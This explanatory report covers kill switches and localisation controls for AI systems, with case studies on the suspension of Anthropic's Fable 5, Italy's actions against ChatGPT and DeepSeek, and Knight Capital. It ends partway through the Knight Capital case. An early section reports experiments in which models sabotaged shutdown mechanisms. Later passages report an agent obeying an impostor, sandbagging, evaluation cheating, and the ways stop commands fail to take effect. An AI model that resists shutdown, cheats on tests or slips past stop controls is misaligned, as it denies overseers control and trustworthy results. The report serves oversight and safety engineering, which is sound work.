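# Switching off or confining AI systems after suspension orders, malfunctions, exploitation and performance failure

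## What the controls are, and what validation leaves uncovered

A deactivation control, better known as a kill switch, is a way to stop an AI system, or one of its functions, without relying on the system's cooperation. A localisation control is a way to confine the system, or a fault in it, to certain places, users, functions or connections while the rest keeps running. The second term is less common, and it covers what security teams call "containment" (keeping a fault or an intruder from spreading) and "isolation" (cutting one machine or account off from the others), as well as what companies call "geoblocking" (blocking a service in one country). It does not refer here to translation or to the country in which a company stores its data.

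Both controls are for systems already in use. Such a system has usually passed validation: someone tested or assessed a given version before use and found that it worked acceptably under stated conditions. Four triggers can still oblige its operator to stop or confine it:

- A suspension order is a binding instruction from an authority to stop or restrict the system.
- A malfunction occurs when the system does something other than what its builders made it to do, as when software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the US stock market with unintended orders in 2012.
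- Exploitation means that someone uses the system, or the access it holds, for harm that its operator did not intend.
- In a performance failure the system runs as built but its results are no longer good enough for the purpose, as with a sepsis-warning model whose alerts a hospital switched off.

The right control depends largely on the trigger. An order covering users in one country requires only localisation, while a program that is deleting the wrong files has to stop. An operator whose localisation controls are too coarse must deactivate the system for everyone, including users unaffected by the problem.

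Experiments have tested whether AI systems cooperate with being shut down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, reviews more than 100,000 trials in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task and then started to shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish the task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over anything a user types. These were staged situations, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless tasks, shutdown scenarios had one of the lowest misbehaviour rates, about 16%. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted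 its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system that has to interpret a stop command itself can therefore resist its owner or obey an impostor.

### Stopping points, and what keeps running

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It has at least two parts: a model that produces text, and a separate program that turns the text into an email, a payment or a database change, using passwords and digital keys that the operator has given it. As Perez points out, a model's plan to avoid shutdown has no effect until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so an operator can halt it by conventional means whatever the model writes. The operator can intervene at several points, but each intervention leaves something in place.

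| Where the operator acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (the address to which programs send requests for the model's output) | New output from the model | Instructions already issued; the program, which may call a different model |
| User account | One user's access | The system for everyone else; the same person under another account |
| Credential (a key, token or password) | New logins with that credential | Sessions and cached tokens from before the change; any accounts the agent has created |
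| Tool, such as a payment interface | Actions through that tool | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| Network connection | Traffic across the cut | Processes on the machines behind the cut; everything sent before it |
| Computing hardware or its power supply | Everything on those machines | Copies on other machines; effects already produced elsewhere |

Much of the table follows Perez's scheme of six sites. He adds that different companies tend to control different sites: the model's provider controls the endpoint, the business that deploys the agent controls its tools, a cloud company may control the servers, and a utility or data centre controls the power. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards. Other sites could be added to the list. In a July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated through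 a shared software repository, where somebody could also have intervened. A model with open weights, whose developer has published the files so that anyone can run a copy, has no single endpoint to close.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and chemical processing to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It lists ways a correct command can fail to take effect, including a credential that the program cached before the operator changed its permissions, child processes that outlive the process that started them, a program that has moved to another machine without the operator's knowledge, and output that automated systems picked up before the command arrived. Most of the listed failures are familiar problems in stopping misbehaving jobs on large computer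 networks. The researchers worked from public documents and used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, so the list shows where to look but not how often each failure occurs.

The difference between stopping a component and stopping a process underlies all these entries. Suppose a retailer's agent approves refunds during the day and a payment service pays them at midnight. At six in the evening, the retailer notices that the agent is approving claims it should refuse, and switches the model off. This stops the component but not the process, because at midnight the payment service will still pay every refund the agent wrongly approved that afternoon. A status page that lists the model as offline won't show this. To stop the process, the retailer also has to hold the payment run, and to confirm that it has stopped, the retailer has to check whether payments are still going out.

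Sometimes the operator instead wants to stop one component while the rest of the process continues. A bank that disables its fraud model still has to process payments, so it needs a fallback, such as staff who check them by hand or an earlier version of the model.

### Five steps, and the price of each delay

Dealing with a trigger takes five steps. Someone or something must detect the problem, decide to act, stop the system, contain what has already spread, and finally reinstate or retire the system. A company can be good at detection but poor at the other four steps.

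An escalator accident illustrates the gap without involving AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the button. In July the same escalator trapped another rider. The hazard was again in plain view and the button was available, and this time someone stopped the escalator within about two minutes.

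For a system that causes harm at a steady rate, the cost of delay follows from a simple relation:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay) + harm that continues after the stop

A hypothetical agent carries out 200 wrong actions a minute. Its operator needs 5 minutes to notice, 30 minutes to decide and 1 minute to carry out the stop, so the agent performs 7,200 wrong actions in total. If the operator buys a monitoring system that detects the fault instantly, the total falls by 1,000 to 6,200. If the operator instead cuts the decision to 1 minute, for instance by authorising the engineer on duty to act without a meeting, the total falls by 5,800 to 1,400. Each minute of delay adds the same number of wrong actions, so shortening the longest delay can prevent the most.

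The last term of the relation matters more as the others shrink. Suppose that 2,000 instructions are waiting in a queue when the stop takes effect, and that they still run because nobody clears it. They raise the total from 7,200 to 9,200 with the slow decision, and from 1,400 to 3,400 with the fast one. In the fast case, more than half of the harm now happens after the stop. Assuming a steady rate is also optimistic. If the rate doubles every ten minutes, as it might when a fault spreads from one copy of a program to the next, the same 36 minutes produce about 32,000 wrong actions instead of 7,200.

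Carlucci and colleagues state that, for any action that matters to safety, overseers must be able to detect a problem and intervene in less time than the system takes to act. Their analysis suggests that current practice falls short. According to developers' public descriptions, human review of a flagged coding session happens about 30 minutes after the session ends, while some agents work for hours or a whole day. A command to kill an instance (one running copy of the system) can therefore arrive after the dangerous output exists, either because the warning waited in a queue or because the company's decision procedure took too long. In the invented example, the agent completes an action every 0.3 seconds, which is too fast for a person to decide whether to intervene. The operator can instead use an automatic stop at a preset threshold or, as Carlucci and colleagues propose for such a gap,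 slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

Decisions are slow partly because nobody knows who should make them. When Carlucci and colleagues combined several developers' published safety frameworks with the relevant laws, they found a named role with authority to widen an AI system's deployment before a full audit, but none with authority to pause or restrict its use. Each company may have given someone that authority without saying so in public documents. Even a named person with a written rule may not act. Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research showing that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches to a runway, although the rules require them to do so every time.

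Operators have reason to hesitate, because a needless stop also does harm. It interrupts people who rely on the service, and a false alarm can make colleagues less willing to obey the next one. Carlucci and colleagues include this second danger among their scenarios. An operator can weigh the two errors in advance. Suppose that waiting half an hour would cost $300,000 if the fault is real, and that a needless stop would cost $20,000. Stopping at once is then better if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 20,000 ÷ 320,000, or about 6%. An operator who waits until the fault is more likely than not will stop far too late. Few people will do this sum calmly during an incident, so the threshold belongs in a rule written before the system goes into use.

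Containment deals with actions whose effects have already left the system, such as sent messages, placed orders and altered records. No stopping point in the table undoes them. The operator has to trace them one by one, cancel credentials the agent obtained (credential revocation), delete accounts it opened and restore settings it changed. Reinstatement, the return of the system to use on stated conditions, then requires a test that addresses the cause of the stop, because otherwise the same fault will return.

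### How a stop should end

Some machines become more dangerous when they lose power suddenly. A chemical reactor controls heat and pressure only while its process runs, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators meant to prevent. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm. The EU's AI Act uses this engineering term in its stop-button rule.

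IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled halt and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the machine always ends up without power. A related standard, ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions.

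The standard does not cover AI agents, but its categories carry over well enough. Killing the agent's program outright resembles category 0. It is quick, but it may interrupt the program partway through an operation, for instance after it has deleted an old record and before it has written the new one, or leave other programs waiting for a file it had locked. Carlucci and colleagues include both outcomes in their list. A category 1 stop would let the program finish or undo its current operation and then cancel its credentials. This suits a faulty bookkeeping agent but not one under an attacker's control, because the attacker keeps access during the shutdown. In an analogue of category 2, the model stays loaded, with its memory and logs intact for investigators, but has no permission to act. This is only as reliable as the barrier that withholds the permissions.

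Under item MANAGE 2.4 of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The accompanying guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, explains superseding as bypassing and applies all these measures to a model, single components or the whole system, so it covers some localisation as well as deactivation. It lists occasions for acting: the system has reached the end of its life, its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, the organisation cannot mitigate them or cannot do so within the law, or monitoring reveals an approaching risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

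NIST's suggested actions include thresholds for deactivation, backup systems, preserving evidence for forensic and legal review, root cause analysis, and criteria for redeployment. They cover the five steps fairly completely but set no time limits, so a company could adopt every item and still take 30 minutes to decide. NIST describes the suggestions as voluntary and says organisations can use as many or as few as they like. It also says at the top of its *Manage* page that it is revising the framework.

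### What validation shows, and how it ceases to hold

Validation supports the limited claim that a particular version of a system performed acceptably with the inputs and under the conditions tested, at the time of the test. That claim can stop describing the deployed system in at least five ways.

A model trained on last year's patients, customers or prices is applied to different ones this year. NIST calls shifts in performance after deployment "drift" and recommends regular monitoring to catch them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a German assessment catalogue (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), has a chapter on "control of dynamics" under each of fairness, transparency and reliability, because an application that meets these requirements when assessed may not meet them later.

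Validation may no longer cover a system once its version or its use changes. When a developer replaces the model behind a service, the service's behaviour can shift overnight while its monitors and permissions are still tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model-swap discontinuity. They also count it as a hazard when an organisation uses a system on a problem outside the range it was validated for, even if the code has not changed.

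Tests usually sample the inputs that ordinary users are likely to send, but an attacker searches for an input that breaks the system and can then send it repeatedly. A weakness that a random input would hit once in a billion times can therefore cause a failure on every attempt.

Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, or up to 1,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test cannot establish this. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to be independent,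 which they seldom are. If the 3,000 cases are variations on 300 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would raise the bound to about 1 in 100.

A system can be barred from running even if it performs exactly as it did in the test. This can happen when a legislature passes a law, a court reads an old one differently, or a regulator concludes that a practice the developer thought lawful is not.

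The most capable models raise a further doubt about whether the test measured the right thing, so a good score from one of them is weaker evidence than the same score from a brake or a valve. Perez reviews demonstrations that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Perez also cites a July 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations.

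### Whether better testing would be enough

A developer could reply that all this is a reason for better tests, and that money spent on kill switches would prevent more harm if it went into finding faults before release. The objection has some merit, because a fault found in the laboratory hurts nobody outside it, while a stop comes after the harm has begun and takes a service away from its users. Better testing would also make stops rarer and help operators set sensible thresholds for them.

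Validation cannot replace these controls, partly because testing can't easily rule out rare failures. Halving the bound on the failure rate takes twice as many trials without a failure, and a popular service is used more in a day than its testers can simulate in months. Older industries have kept both validation and stop controls, even though their machines are far more predictable. Operators of chemical plants, for example, must analyse their hazards in advance, and they also install sensors and valves that shut the process down automatically. Perez argues that the law should prepare for failure as a normal event in complex and tightly coupled systems, and he would add a second layer of safeguards in case the stop itself fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise lists evaluating a system and interrupting it as separate parts of the capacity to control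 AI, and an institution can be strong in one and weak in the other.

Some of the testing should cover the controls themselves, since an untested kill switch is also an unvalidated system. A drill can measure the three delays and show what continues after the stop. Attackers also target these mechanisms. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez reports that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

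Testing helps least when the reason for switching off or confining a system comes from outside it. An authority can order a company to suspend a product that has passed every test, on grounds that the company disputes or does not fully know, and give it hours to comply. The company may then have to cut off all its users, rather than one group, if its localisation controls cannot separate them finely enough.

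## Suspension orders: Claude Fable 5 worldwide, ChatGPT in Italy

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received an order of this kind on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier it had released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic was therefore already using localisation controls before the order, restricting one version to certain customers and the other to certain functions.

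According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object.

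### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

The order came after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

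The 90-minute deadline set in the telephone call passed at 2:30 with Fable 5 still available. The formal directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., a little over four and a half hours later.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

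Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could not distinguish foreign nationals in the United States from Americans. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available, which gave customers a fallback.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals inside it. The regulations count a person as foreign if he or she is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so a French citizen living lawfully in Chicago could be allowed access. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know each user's location and legal status, which a passport check would not have established. Often it does not know who the user is, because its customer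 is a company and the user is one of that company's employees.

### Why the order turned on nationality

Officials had apparently wanted the models taken down for everyone, Americans included. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues that the order referred to nationality because the government used export-control law, which depends on whether the recipient is foreign. He finds no other US statute that would have let the government withdraw a model from Americans as directly and quickly. If he is right, Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality produced the result the government had first asked for.

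Even for foreign users, the legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown describes the letter as the first time the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, was not an export. The Harvard essay applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users receive answers but not the model itself. The department could reply that a user can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay argues that this is a weak basis, since the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as its release.

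In June, the operator had to obey the directive and leave others to argue about the authority behind it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case after access returned. No court settled the question of authority. Congress has since received a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

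### The dispute over the reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

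Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced nothing dangerous. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so withdrawing a model over each one would halt new releases across the industry.

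Anthropic had an obvious interest in these test results, but they did get some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Christakis cites *New York Times* reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading. The government did not publish its own technical assessment with the order. At a congressional hearing in July, described by S&P Global (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision because a letter of this type does not require them to.

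The public evidence supports Anthropic's narrow technical claim that this bypass gave users little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show whether officials had grounds to fear a worse one. Either way, the operator needs a way to stop the system that works even when it believes the order is mistaken. Under such an order, it also no longer sets the threshold for stopping. An operator deciding for itself can weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from a needless stop, whereas an authority that orders a stop leaves the company and its users to bear most of the harm if the stop was needless.

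Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can discover the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale could let companies and governments agree on a trigger in advance, although they could still disagree about the scores.

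European politicians worried instead about depending on AI that others control. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the episode a clear case of a "kill switch", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can cut off. A spokesman for the European Commission said it further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Christakis objects that a government targeting Europe would hardly have accepted Americans losing the models too. His argument depends partly on press accounts of what officials wanted, but the worldwide loss of access is beyond dispute. The motive made no practical difference to a European bank that used Fable 5 to find holes in its software. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and adds that it extends well beyond Europe.

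### Reinstatement in stages

Part of the service came back after two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter listed the organisations in an annex, that he reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that the controls still applied to Fable 5.

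This exemption let Anthropic check whether a user's employer was on the approved list instead of checking the user's nationality, which it could not do. To give access to an engineer at an approved power company, for example, Anthropic only had to connect the company's corporate account. This made localisation practical for organisations that the government had chosen, but not for the general public.

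Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained available to a limited set of organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

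Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This repair addressed the stated cause of the suspension, as a condition for reinstatement should, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the new safeguards and those of the version the government had forced off the market and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

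According to Perez, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit the staged, evidence-based return to service. In this case, the company and the department negotiated the return while the models were off. On 12 June, customers could not know whether the suspension would last days or months.

### An order that followed a border

Three years earlier, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, had given OpenAI an order that was much easier to limit to one country. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the Garante's president issued the order as an emergency measure on his own authority, and the full board later ratified it (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

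The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people located in Italy, so it covered an American tourist in Rome but not an Italian living in Paris. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, without closing it anywhere else. A website can estimate a visitor's country from the connection's network address, though people can evade such a block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their traffic through another country.

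Blocking ChatGPT stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations in Italy, but it could not remove what the model had already learned from text about people there, many of whom had never used the chatbot. The Garante therefore set further conditions when it offered, on 11 April, to suspend the ban. OpenAI had to meet most of them by 30 April. They covered the information given to people about their data, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for processing that data. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

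ChatGPT returned at the end of April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with producing, within weeks, a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and an age-verification system. The Garante had also required an information campaign, but the deadline for it fell after the service had returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches of data-protection law and found that the company had not carried out the campaign. By letting the service return first, the Garante had given up its most direct way to enforce that condition, which was to keep ChatGPT off until OpenAI met it.

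A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It reasoned that Ireland's regulator had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, when that regulator recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its sole establishment in the European Economic Area, and that the Garante should then have passed the unfinished case to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the case concerned the 2024 decision, not the 2023 ban. Immediately after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

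### DeepSeek, Grok and narrower limits

On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek 20 days to explain what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered within two days. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed their app from the local app stores, and were not subject to EU data-protection law.

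The Garante checked the same day. The app was indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, and a code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it, but people in Italy could still use the chatbot through the website. The Garante found the companies' reply wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum article described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

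The two Italian cases differ largely in how willing the operator was to comply. OpenAI blocked access itself, negotiated and restored the service within about a month. When a company rejects the order, the regulator has to turn to others, such as app stores or internet providers, each of which controls only one route to the service.

Authorities can also seek to stop one function of a service instead of the whole service. In August 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts this way permanently, and users kept access to both the network and the chatbot.

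In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. That month, X also restricted the editing of photographs of real people and said it would block the generation of images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. A national block is easy to test but cuts off the whole service. Blocking one kind of image leaves the rest of the service running, but it requires software that can recognise every variation of the forbidden request and the country it comes from.

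### What an operator needs before an order arrives

An operator can obey a partial suspension order only if it can tell who or what the order covers. The main kinds of partial order differ in what the operator has to check and how that check can fail.

| What the order restricts | What the operator can check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users in one country | Network address, billing address or device location | VPN users get through; travellers may lose a service they use at home |
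| Users of certain nationalities or residence status | Identity and residence documents | Documents expire or are forged; several people share one account |
| Everyone outside a list of organisations | Contracts and company accounts | Contractors and subsidiaries are hard to place; thieves use valid accounts |
| One function, such as editing photographs | The content of requests and results | Disguised requests pass, and the filter blocks harmless ones |

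If an order bars 50 million of a service's users and the operator's check excludes 99% of them, 500,000 still have access. A regulator may tolerate that many exceptions in a national block meant to make a company negotiate, but a company that faces criminal penalties for each forbidden transfer has good reason to switch the system off for everyone.

After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would have made a narrower shutdown possible. But the operator would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, and keep them secure, in case a government one day asks. It would also have to justify collecting them to regulators like the Garante, which penalise companies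 for processing personal data without a proper basis. That burden looks too great for a general-purpose chatbot, but checking people individually is much more reasonable for the few organisations that use a model as sensitive as Mythos 5.

The boundary also has to be built into the software before the order arrives. Anthropic could not have designed a nationality check, collected the documents and tested the result in an afternoon. An operator can prepare by recording the country and customer organisation for every account, and by making sure it can withdraw each model and function separately. Its partners need matching controls. Customers also reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so a boundary enforced only on Anthropic's own website would have left those routes open. Anthropic had to restore access on each service separately. Some regulators prepare the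 boundary themselves by granting permission area by area, as California had done before it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise.

Finally, the operator has to show that the control worked. The Garante ran a simple test of this on DeepSeek, trying every obvious route and finding one that still worked. For a geographic block, an operator can send test requests from inside and outside the country and keep logs showing that the system answered none from the blocked side after the cut-off. Proving that no foreign national used a model inside the United States would require reliable records about every user. A worldwide shutdown is much easier to demonstrate, since any successful request reveals a breach. This gives a cautious operator another reason to shut off more than the order requires.

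### Copies that nobody can recall

All these measures depend on the operator still controlling the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because users reached it through computers that Anthropic or its partners ran. Users received the model's answers but never its weights, the numbers a model learns during training. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the weights and architecture together make up the entire functioning model.

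A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the whole model to anyone who downloads them. It can later delete the files from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but existing copies can keep running without any contact with the developer. The developer has no central account to close or credential to revoke, and it generally doesn't know who holds a copy. Holders can also alter the model and pass it on under another name. An authority can still order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, or make its use illegal, but the authority then has to find and compel each holder separately.

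The fix that allowed Fable 5 to return would also fail for a model with open weights. Anthropic's new classifier is a separate system that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running a downloaded model could leave such a filter out. Developers of open-weight models can therefore set limits for every copy only before publication.

How much this matters depends on the reason for the order. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the Italian ban could not reach copies that people in Italy already ran on their own machines. But those copies need not send any data to China, so they avoid much of what worried the Garante. If an order is aimed at dangerous abilities, running the model locally does not remove the concern. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, releases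 its Kimi models with open weights. If those tests were sound, the US government removed one route to that ability for 19 days while another remained available and could not be recalled.

Open weights appeal to users who fear a sudden cut-off. In response to the June order, the French politician Jordan Bardella called for support for Mistral, a French developer that has released many of its models with open weights. A European hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it when a government orders the developer to stop offering it. If the model later proves dangerous, the developer can warn the hospital, but the hospital has to switch off its own copy.

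## Malfunction: Knight Capital and the kill-switch rules in finance

On 1 August 2012, a trading program malfunctioned at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. Knight owned the program and ran it on eight servers it controlled, so it could have cut the program off from the stock exchanges without asking anybody. But the program sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, published its findings in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

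The program, SMARS, was automated trading software that followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data. The case is still the clearest record of an operator that had a warning but no prepared way to stop. The SEC established what the staff saw, what they tried and which procedures they lacked, and companies seldom publish that much about AI failures. The remedy also applies to machine learning, because a firm can disconnect either kind of program from an exchange in the same way.

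### How an abandoned function came back

SMARS took large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded the full amount. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

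The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code for the programme to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages usually helps because a fault can show up on one server before it reaches the others. It helped little here because the exchange's programme had not begun and orders presumably did not yet carry the flag.

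At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff e-mails that named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They had almost an hour and a half to diagnose the fault before it caused any losses.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second.

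By the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Forty-five minutes spent on a diagnosis

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The trades went into an account for items that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, and the firm had set a $2 million limit on that account. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they increased by about $148 million a minute and passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its monitoring tool showed positions without their limits, gave no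 automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies that lost too much money, but it had not built one for SMARS.

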